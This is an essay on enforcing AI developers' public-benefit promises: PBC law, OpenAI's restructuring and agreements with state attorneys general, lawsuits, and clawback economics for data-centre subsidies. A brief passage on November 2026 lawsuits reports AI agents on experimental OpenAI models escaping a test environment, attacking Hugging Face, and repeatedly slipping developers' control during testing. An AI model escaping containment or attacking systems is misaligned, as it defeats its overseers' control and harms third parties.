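At least every two years, a Delaware PBC must send its shareholders a statement of how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must give the board's objectives, the standards it chose for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. The company does not have to publish the statement or let an outsider check it. OpenAI must report annually and publicly because of its agreement with California, not because of Delaware law, although Ebrahim (2026) describes a PBC's report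 as annual and public.

Marquis (2025), in *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*, calls shareholders' right to sue a hollow remedy because the harms of AI fall largely on people who own no shares. Suing also requires a 2 per cent stake if the company is private. For OpenAI, that stake was worth $10 billion when investors valued the company at $500 billion in October 2025. If OpenAI lists its shares, as it plans to, $2 million worth will be enough, which a pension fund or a wealthy campaigner could afford. A successful shareholder might win a court order but probably little money, since Delaware lets companies shield directors from damages for this kind of failure.

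A PBC's shareholders can also vote to give up that status. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, began as a PBC and dropped the status in May 2024, as CNBC later reported. Marquis still described xAI as a PBC in July 2025.

### OpenAI's mission and the profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. Lévesque notes that its application for tax-exempt status gave its goal as advancing digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". By 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it created a for-profit subsidiary under the non-profit's control and capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their money, and profit beyond the caps would go to the non-profit.

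In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the business into a PBC that the non-profit would no longer control. After objections from campaigners and talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 that the non-profit would keep control, but still planned to remove the caps. It completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26 per cent stake in the business, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

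Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition that opposed the change, puts the non-profit's earlier holding at about 2 per cent, plus the right to all profit above the caps. Whether the public gained from the exchange depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old terms gave the non-profit 2 per cent of the first $1 trillion paid to owners and everything above that. If OpenAI paid out $500 billion in total, the non-profit would get $10 billion under the old terms and $130 billion under the new ones. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, it would get about $4 trillion under the old terms and $1.3 trillion, plus whatever the warrant added, under the new ones. On these invented figures, the new terms are better for the public as long as OpenAI's total payout is below about $1.3 trillion.

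OpenAI therefore gave up the part of its promise that most resembled the Windfall Clause, under which a company shares profits only once they become enormous. OpenAI says the stake and the warrant should make the foundation the largest long-term beneficiary of its success. Outsiders can't check the comparison because OpenAI has not fully disclosed either the old caps or the size of the warrant. Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the tenfold target gives the foundation a financial reason to favour speed over caution.

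### What California and Delaware obtained

Either attorney general could have gone to court to block the restructuring, but they negotiated instead. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the state agreed not to object, provided that the information OpenAI had supplied was accurate and complete. Delaware issued a statement with nearly the same terms. The main ones are:

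- The foundation appoints the PBC's directors, and the PBC needs its written approval to change the mission.
- On safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the foundation's board can halt the release of a model.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors must serve on its board alone.
- The PBC must publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates progress towards its mission.
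- The foundation must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or mission.

Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the concessions would "ensure charitable assets are used for their intended purpose".

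The strictest of these terms concern safety. When the PBC's directors decide how much to charge poor countries or whether to share profits, they may weigh the mission against shareholders' returns, as directors of any Delaware PBC may. The memorandum's preamble describes OpenAI as "committed to creating jobs, economic stimulus, and problem-solving that Californians need", but a preamble does not normally create duties, and this one does not specify how many jobs. The numbered terms describe OpenAI as "now able to expand its footprint" in California, but they require it only to keep its headquarters there, not to expand.

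The annual report requirement is the term closest to a benefit condition. Bonta could sue if OpenAI never published a report. He would have a harder time arguing that a published report showed too little progress, because the memorandum sets no measure or minimum for progress.

The foundation's board can also choose to give up its controlling shares. The notice period gives the attorney general time to sue, but no power to veto. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Aguilar and Bracy (2026) call on the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share offerings, to step in too.

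### The foundation's $25 billion

OpenAI announced the foundation's $25 billion commitment when it completed the restructuring, a day after it signed the memorandum. The memorandum doesn't mention the money and excludes any understanding outside its own text, so California cannot enforce the commitment as a term of the deal.

The commitment has no timetable. Taylor expected the foundation to invest $1 billion in the year from March 2026. Even if all of that counted toward the commitment, meeting it at that rate would take 25 years.

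The grants the OpenAI Foundation has documented are much smaller than the $25 billion commitment. According to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, the fund gave $40.5 million to 208 community organisations in December 2025 and later another $9.5 million, partly to groups that relieve medical debt or look for new uses for existing drugs. The foundation has committed another $50 million to the fund for 2026. OpenAI had announced the fund before the $25 billion commitment, so the fund's grants are not evidence of progress on that commitment.

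The foundation's 2025 tax filing shows about $41 million in grants and a stake in OpenAI worth about $167 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The planned $1 billion is 0.6 per cent of that stake. Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that a private foundation would have to pay out about 5 per cent a year, which here would be more than $8 billion.

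That rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which is a different kind of charity. The foundation started 2025 with only about $14 million on hand, and nearly all of its wealth is in a company that has not yet listed its shares, so a slow first year is understandable. If the foundation held on to its wealth for decades, an attorney general could still act, but would have to prove that its directors had neglected their duties, which is much harder than proving a missed payment.

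### The critics' report card

In May 2026 the coalition EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to order an independent valuation of the foundation's assets and to review its governance, according to a press release from the Economic Security Project. In October the coalition published the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), which assesses the first year under the agreement.

The report card concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements on control "but not the intent". Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the PBC's board, so they are largely supervising themselves. OpenAI had to have a second foundation director who was not on the PBC's board, and it met this requirement on 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline, by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The report card correctly calls this the bare minimum, but the attorneys general had not asked for more.

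Its criticism of conflicts of interest is stronger. It reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman and two other OpenAI leaders own shares. Courts have long experience judging whether a charity's directors enriched themselves through their positions, and could examine these deals without deciding what benefits humanity.

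The report card also makes the misleading claim that OpenAI dropped safety from its mission as part of the restructuring. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had changed the mission statement in its tax filings six times, and that the latest version no longer refers to safety. OpenAI says it rephrased the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and planned to achieve this mainly by trying to build safe AGI. That wording was already in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which the memorandum requires the PBC to keep publishing.

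OpenAI maintains that its mission still drives it, and Taylor says the foundation's work is just beginning. Some evidence suggests that the foundation has real power over safety. Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, testified in May that the committee had formally requested delays to two models and that OpenAI had not resisted. But in September, Not For Private Gain found no sign that the committee had its own staff, and OpenAI had not yet published its first report on the mission.

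### Musk v. Altman

Kolter testified in the case that came closest to deciding whether OpenAI had broken its founding promise. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued in August 2024. He claimed that his donations had created a charitable trust, which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had breached by building a business for private gain. He wanted $150 billion transferred to charity and the for-profit structure undone. Altman and Brockman replied that Musk had demanded control, left when they refused, and sued only after starting a competitor.

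Musk had to sue within three years of the breach, or of when he should have known of it, so the case depended on whether that period began before August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that it had created the for-profit business in 2019. Musk argued that the breach was not complete until 2023, when, by his account, a $10 billion investment from Microsoft led OpenAI to remove the profit caps.

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. It therefore never considered whether a charitable trust existed or whether anyone had breached it, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters the jury had found that Musk's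 accounts were "stories, not facts", although it had ruled only on timing.

Musk's lawyer planned to appeal. The judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*), and appeal courts seldom overturn findings of fact. Even if Musk won the appeal, the likely result would be another hearing rather than a ruling that OpenAI had broken its promise.

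California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has ten years to enforce a charitable trust, so the deadline that Musk missed is less of an obstacle for the state. But because Bonta agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring, he would probably have to show that the company had misinformed him or broken the terms of their agreement.

### Anthropic's trust and Google's ordinary board

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. This power is like the OpenAI Foundation's, but the trustees don't hold a large share of the company's wealth for the public. Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general supervises its assets. The company and certain long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust's terms, but the public cannot. A large enough majority of shareholders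 can change the trust without the trustees' consent.

Google DeepMind's mission is to build AI "responsibly to benefit humanity", but its parent company, Alphabet, is an ordinary for-profit corporation whose directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Google had made the pledge voluntarily, so the public had no obvious way to enforce it.

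Lévesque compared the three structures for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, and concluded that all three companies resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest". The best evidence is that OpenAI removed its profit cap, giving up a public claim on its profits to attract investors. All three companies also need enormous sums for computing power. Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

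"Any" is too strong, however. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and lost government business as a result. The refusal may have won it other customers, but it was a commercial risk. The two delays at OpenAI probably cost it something too.

Outside assessments also vary more than one would expect if the market alone determined how developers behave. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and xAI a failing one, although both compete for the same investors. The grades concern safety rather than benefits, and they don't closely follow legal form either, since xAI was once a PBC. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than Lévesque's. Some developers have given up money for their principles, but no charter or trust has clearly forced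 one to do so against its leaders' wishes.

### Which statements a court can test

A plaintiff can sue under consumer-protection law even if the developer isn't a charity and the plaintiff owns no shares, but must identify a statement that a court can find false or misleading. Courts distinguish factual claims from "puffery", praise so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would rely on it. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own. A claim that a pizza contained no preservatives would be factual, because a laboratory could test it.

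The same distinction applies to AI. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" and claimed that its service could replace a human lawyer. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

| Statement by a developer | How a court would probably see it |
|---|---|
| AI will benefit all of humanity | Puffery or opinion |
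| Everyone should have a chance at "a meaningful share in the prosperity AI creates", as Altman and Pachocki write | An aspiration, since nobody can say what share is meaningful |
| We expect to spend $1 billion next year | A forecast, misleading if the speaker did not believe it or had no basis for it |
| Our software finds 95 per cent of lung cancers | A fact, which the company needs evidence to support |
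| We monitor every test of our models | A fact, which could be false on the day the company states it |

A failed forecast is not necessarily deceptive, so the plaintiff usually has to show what the speaker knew or intended at the time, perhaps from internal emails. Any award would also depend on the plaintiff's loss. A customer who paid $20 a month partly because a developer promised cures might recover $240 for a year's subscription, but the court would not make the developer produce a cure.

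A legislature can avoid some of these problems by making a company's own written commitments binding. California's SB 53 does this for safety. The largest developers must follow the frameworks they publish, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it had complied and that the wording of its framework was ambiguous, Fortune (2026) reported. Another watchdog complaint, in September, concerned risk assessments that OpenAI had committed to publishing but had not published, according to Forlini (2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This kind of complaint is easier to settle, because anyone can check whether a company has published a document.

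But a developer can respond to this kind of law by promising less. In May 2026 OpenAI wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules, which Not For Private Gain found weaker than the company's existing one. The older document provides for working with outside evaluators, while the new one says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". A law that made benefit promises binding could also lead developers to promise less, unless it set a minimum for those promises.

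### The lawsuits of November 2026

In mid-November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes a case about deceptive safety claims and models that could endanger the public. The lawsuit arose from a July incident in which AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days.

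California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, while assuring the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing and obstructed the state's investigation. Bonta sued under California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws rather than for breach of the 2025 memorandum, so he can compare what the company told the public with what its staff were doing, without having to prove that OpenAI's directors put profit before the mission.

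The complaint acknowledges that AI has great potential to achieve scientific breakthroughs and boost growth, but argues that it can do so only if companies develop it safely. It presents those benefits as a reason for safeguards, not as something OpenAI promised and failed to deliver.

On 12 November the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The groups rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. They may have to show that they have lost money themselves. California's supreme court made this easier in 2023, when it ruled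 that an organisation can meet the requirement if it spent its own resources responding to a practice that threatened its mission.

Both lawsuits ask the court to stop or prevent harm, which courts do routinely. A judge can order a company to monitor or end its tests and can check whether it complied, but cannot order it to discover a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. Someone still waiting for a promised cure is also legally no worse off than before the promise, whereas Hugging Face had to deal with an attack.

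A lawsuit over benefits would have a better chance if it challenged a false claim about benefits already delivered. Suppose OpenAI claimed in its first report on its mission that its models had helped treat 50,000 patients, but its records showed 5,000. Bonta could argue that the report was deceptive and did not meet the memorandum's terms, and he would not need to define the benefit of humanity to win.

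## The mechanisms compared on one project

A court can punish a developer for a false report about benefits, but a state can set the penalty for a broken promise before it grants a permission. Suppose a state gives a developer a $400 million tax break for an AI campus in return for three promises. Keeping them would cost the developer $150 million over ten years.

| Promise | Cost to the developer |
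|---|---|
| 400 permanent jobs | $60 million |
| Training for 2,000 local people | $30 million |
| Free computing time for public researchers | $60 million |

The developer needs many of the workers anyway, so the cost of the jobs covers only the hiring it would otherwise have avoided.

### When it pays to keep a promise

A developer that cares only about money will deliver when:

C ≤ p × L

C is the cost of delivery, p is the chance that the state finds a breach and punishes it, and L is what the developer then loses. The economist Gary Becker applied much the same reasoning to crime in 1968.

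If the state can claw back the whole tax break, L is $400 million. When p is 0.3, the expected loss is $120 million, so the developer saves $30 million on average by breaking its promises. When p is 0.5, the expected loss is $200 million, so keeping its promises is cheaper. The two options cost the same on average at p = 0.375.

That threshold can be hard to meet, because officials have to notice the breach, decide to act and then collect the money. If the chances of these three steps are 80, 60 and 75 per cent, p is only 0.36. The expected loss is then $144 million, and breach is still profitable.

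Nobody knows the value of p for American subsidies. In *Who's Afraid of Sunlight*, Jensen and Thrall (2021) studied the Texas Enterprise Fund, which gives companies cash grants in return for jobs. The fund had made 164 grants by late 2017, and 61 companies had paid clawbacks. Texas recovered money fairly often, but p also depends on how many companies broke their terms without paying. Good Jobs First's *Money-Back Guarantees for Taxpayers* found that even states with adequate monitoring often failed to act decisively on breaches.

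A state that cannot raise p can raise L instead. At p = 0.3, the developer would have to risk losing $500 million, so the contract would need a $100 million penalty on top of full repayment. Securing the debt also helps. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Marysville, Ohio, can recover up to three years of taxes if a data centre stops operating for more than a year, and that a lien on the property secures the claim.

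Delay weakens the deterrent. If the state recovers the $400 million five years later without interest, the present value of the developer's loss is about $272 million at a discount rate of 8 per cent. Even at p = 0.5, the expected loss falls to $136 million and breach becomes profitable again.

The condition also has to hold for each promise separately. If the state can recover money only for missing jobs, the developer can drop the training and computing and save $90 million at no risk. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong rewards for measured tasks can draw effort away from unmeasured ones. The developer might fill every job but offer researchers computing time only on old chips in the middle of the night. The contract should specify the chips and the hours, and let the researchers report any failure, since they would be the first to notice.

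A very large penalty may deter less than a smaller one that the developer expects to pay. If losing its licence would cost the developer $5 billion but it sees only a 1 per cent chance of losing it, the expected loss is $50 million, a third of the cost of delivery. With a $200 million deposit and a 90 per cent chance of forfeiture, the expected loss is $180 million.

### Paying after delivery

If the state pays only after verifying that the developer has delivered, the full $400 million is at stake from the start. The developer has to prove that it delivered before it is paid, so officials do not have to catch a breach or recover any money. Delivering costs the developer $150 million and earns it $400 million.

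The result still depends on how often the inspector catches false claims. If the inspector wrongly approved half of them, a developer making a false claim would still expect to lose $200 million, enough to make delivery worthwhile. If the inspector approved two-thirds, the expected loss would be too small to do so. Wisconsin avoided paying Foxconn for 2019 by checking the company's job count.

The developer would have to spend its own money before being paid, and borrowing $150 million for five years at 8 per cent would add about $70 million in interest. Yearly payments would reduce the problem, because the developer would spend $15 million a year on its promises and receive $40 million after each annual check.

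Payment on delivery works badly for discoveries. Suppose the developer instead promised a new cancer drug, at the same cost of $150 million but with a 10 per cent chance of success. Its expected payment would be $40 million, so it would have no financial reason to try. The state would have to offer $1.5 billion for the developer to break even. The state would do better to pay for things the developer controls, such as computing time for cancer researchers.

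A developer acting in good faith can still break a promise within its control, for example because of a recession. In *Owens-Brockway, VWS and the Problem of 100% Clawbacks*, a commentary on two cases, the law firm Kutak Rock objects to governments recovering a whole award when a company stops performing near the end of its contract. The objection is fair, because if the campus closed after nine good years, the public would already have received most of what it paid for.

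The state could reduce the sum at risk by $40 million for each year of full delivery. The developer's remaining cost would fall by $15 million a year, so the same p of 0.375 would be enough throughout.

### Profit sharing and a community contract

Now suppose the state gives the same tax break but asks for a share of the profits instead of the three promises. The developer agrees to pay a fifth of the campus's profit above $2 billion over ten years. The state receives $300 million if the campus earns $3.5 billion, and nothing if it earns $2 billion or less.

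This agreement secures no jobs, training or computing time. The state could use the $300 million to buy training and computing, but it might wait ten years for the money. The agreement also requires someone to decide what one campus earns, whereas the Windfall Clause would apply to a whole company's profit. If the campus sells computing power only to its owner, the owner can set the price so low that the campus shows no profit. A charge based on electricity use would be harder to avoid, but the developer would owe money even in a bad year.

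Profit sharing also needs a penalty. If the developer only has to pay the $300 million it already owed when it is caught hiding the profit, it can expect to gain by hiding it whenever p, the chance of being caught, is below 1. At p = 0.5, getting caught would have to cost the developer at least $600 million in total to remove that expected gain.

A community contract would secure the training more reliably. The city and a local college could sign an agreement with the developer for a $30 million training fund, backed by a letter of credit like Lancaster's, so the training would no longer depend on whether the developer thought its promise worth keeping. The contract could also limit noise and water use, which the state's tax agreement might not cover.

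The agreement would need to specify the number of jobs and a fixed payment for each one the developer failed to create. St. Louis has drafted terms of this kind, according to the Federation of American Scientists, whereas Pima County, Arizona, agreed that it could not ask a court to make the developer meet its obligations. The agreement would probably leave out the computing time, because researchers elsewhere in the state would not be part of the negotiations. Their universities could sign as well, but the city would have little reason to bargain for them.

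AI Now Institute's *Considerations for Community Benefits Agreements* warns that each of these contracts covers only one project and that a few negotiators may make concessions without the rest of the community's consent. It favors legislation instead. A state law could set minimum terms for every campus and let each town negotiate for more.

### The mechanisms side by side

For the invented campus, the state could pay for jobs and computing once they are delivered and leave the training to the community contract, but other promises need different mechanisms.

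| Mechanism | When the public pays | Who verifies | Who can enforce | Who bears honest failure | Promises it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax break with clawback | Before delivery | State or city auditors, often using company reports | The government that signed | The developer, unless officials waive repayment | Jobs and investment |
| Payment on delivery | After delivery | The paying agency or an outside auditor | The paying agency, by withholding money | The developer | Jobs, training and computing time |
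| Profit sharing | Before any profit | Accountants | The government that signed | The public, which receives nothing | A share of unexpected success |
| Community contract | When it gives consent or tax relief | The city or local groups | Whoever signed | The developer for fixed payments; residents for "good faith" promises | Training funds, local services, limits on noise and water |
| Large-load tariff | Only if the developer's charges fall short | The utility, by meter | The utility and its commission | The developer, then other customers once the contract ends | Protection from higher bills |
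| Conditional licence | No payment, but permission comes first | The regulator | The regulator | The developer, and users if the licence ends | Access or data that only the developer has |
| Lawsuit over public statements | After the developer has benefited from them | A court, using company records | Officials and some customers | The public, since an honest mistake is seldom deception | Factual claims about benefits delivered |

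### Changing the deal after the money is spent

A developer can also avoid a penalty by persuading officials to change the promise. Jensen and Thrall found that Texas had amended 56 of its 164 grant contracts, apparently without telling the public. They obtained the amendments to 48 of these contracts. A few made only technical changes, such as recording a company's new name, but most reduced the number of jobs promised, delayed the deadline or broadened the definition of a job.

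Some of these changes were reasonable. In 2008, Lockheed Martin's target fell from 800 jobs to 550, and its grant also fell, from $5.48 million to $4 million. Others were harder to defend. The bank Comerica received $3.5 million to move its headquarters to Dallas and create 200 jobs. Five years later, Texas let it count 15 executives, including its chief executive, as new jobs if they moved to Dallas or Houston. In another case, the state reduced a company's target one day before the deadline.

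As in Texas, staff in New York regularly lowered job targets to match what companies had delivered, according to a 2016 state audit reported by Nonprofit Quarterly.

Companies with amended contracts were 15 to 24 percentage points more likely to challenge Jensen and Thrall's request for the records, while those that had already paid a public clawback were less likely to. The sample is small, and a company may have other reasons for secrecy. But some companies accepted smaller grants, apparently to avoid a public clawback, so bad publicity may be a substantial part of L. Amending a contract in secret removes that part of the penalty.

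Officials often agree to amendments because they have already spent money they cannot get back. Suppose the state has built $80 million of roads for the campus, and in year four the developer threatens to leave unless it can stop providing free computing. If the roads would be worth only $20 million without the campus, the state may prefer to give in. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A developer that foresees it can promise free computing knowing that it may never have to keep the promise.

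Governments can do the same to developers. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described an "obsolescing bargain", in which a foreign investor loses bargaining power once it has built a mine or factory it cannot move. A data centre is just as hard to move. *Data center tax breaks under fire in the Midwest* (Shea, 2026) reports that the governors of two leading Midwestern data-centre states had frozen tax breaks by June 2026. By September, Amazon, Meta and Google risked losing exemptions meant to last for decades, according to *States That Gave Data Centers Billions in Tax Breaks Are Now Ripping* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

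Developers that expect this will ask for more money at the start or for guarantees like El Paso's 35 years. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that governments grant tax exemptions only if they can reopen negotiations after five years, because nobody yet understands the economics of these projects well enough. That would protect the public from a bad forecast, but a developer would give little weight to any tax relief promised after year five. A better compromise might be a contract that specifies which events let either side reopen it, such as investment reaching twice the forecast.

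Jensen and Thrall want independent enforcers and clear rules for amendments. For the invented campus, a separate body that ruled on waivers could also rule on amendments, and the legislature could vote on any change worth more than, say, $5 million.

### Competition between states

A developer that dislikes one state's terms can ask another for a better offer. *Bidding for Firms* (Slattery, 2025) models this competition as an auction in which each state bids up to the value it places on the company. The study used subsidy deals from 2002 to 2017, according to Microeconomic Insights' *Bidding for Firms*.

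Competition can do some good by sending a company to the place that values it most. Slattery estimated that it raised total welfare by less than 5 per cent compared with a ban on subsidies, and that companies captured all of the gain. If one state values a campus at $450 million and a rival with an equally good site values it at $390 million, bidding will push the subsidy up to about $390 million. The winning state keeps only about $60 million, and may lose even that if it has overestimated the benefits.

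Conditions make a state's bid less attractive to the developer. The $400 million tax break is worth $250 million to the developer once it has paid for its promises, so a neighbouring state that offered $260 million with no conditions would win. With weak enforcement, the same conditions would cost the developer less than $150 million, because it could break them when that was cheaper. Weak enforcement therefore lets a state announce impressive promises and still make a competitive offer, which suits both the developer and the state's officials.

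The state could instead offer $250 million without conditions and itself spend the other $150 million on training and computing time. The developer would be no worse off, and there would be no promise to enforce. Prices would determine whether the public gained. If computing time that costs the developer $60 million would cost the state $150 million on the market, the state should ask the developer for it. But training may cost a local college no more than it costs the developer, so the state could pay the college for that.

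California also makes companies compete for a subsidy. PPIC's *A Hiring Incentive That Works* explains that under the California Competes Tax Credit, each company states how much credit it needs in return for specific hiring commitments, and the state chooses among the applicants. A company that asks for too much may lose to one that asks for less. This kind of competition would be harder to create for a single huge campus, since a state may have only one serious applicant and several rival states. It could work better if many developers wanted the state's limited grid capacity.

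### What stricter terms can achieve

Even with perfect enforcement, a company might have created the same jobs without the subsidy. *The effect of economic development incentives and clawback provisions on job creation* (Jensen, 2017) compared companies in Maryland's and Virginia's main incentive programmes with similar companies outside them and found essentially no effect on jobs. Leaving out companies that had faced clawbacks did not reveal a larger effect. The remaining companies had presumably met their terms, but they had not added more jobs than similar companies without the subsidy.

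Donegan, Lester and Lowe (2018), in *Striking a Balance*, reached a similar conclusion for the whole country. They studied 2,604 deals in which companies promised to create or keep at least 100 jobs, and found that the subsidised workplaces created no more jobs than similar unsubsidised ones. The largest did especially badly, which is a poor sign for AI campuses. But the data end in 2014, and the study left out the biggest deals.

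*The Employment Effects of State Hiring Credits*, by Neumark and Grijalva, offers more encouraging evidence. It found that tax credits for hiring seemed to raise job growth when states could recover the money after a missed target. States that write such terms may also choose companies more carefully, so the clawbacks may not explain all of the extra growth. The finding may not apply to data centres either, because their tax breaks mostly reward buying equipment rather than adding workers.

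Strict terms may also lead developers to promise less. A developer that expects to create 400 jobs, but fears a bad year, might promise only 250 if it would lose the whole tax break for a shortfall. The lower number could be more useful to the state, because officials could plan around it. Abilene's guaranteed minimum of 57 jobs was a better basis for a decision than an optimistic forecast of 100. But if the state pays for 250 jobs and the developer has no reason to create more, the public may get fewer jobs than it would have under a looser agreement.

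In 1976, the economist Martin Weitzman analysed a partial solution, a bonus scheme for Soviet factories. In a version for AI developers, the state lets the developer choose its own target and credits it with $400,000 for each job promised. The state deducts $600,000 for each promised job the developer fails to create and adds $100,000 for each job beyond the target. Suppose the developer will actually create 400 jobs.

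| Jobs promised | Calculation | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | $120 million + $10 million for 100 extra jobs | $130 million |
| 400 | $160 million | $160 million |
| 500 | $200 million − $60 million for 100 missing jobs | $140 million |

The developer earns most by promising what it expects to deliver. The state would still have to verify the jobs before paying. It would also have to decide how much a job is worth, since even an accurate forecast of 400 jobs doesn't justify a subsidy if the developer would have created them anyway.
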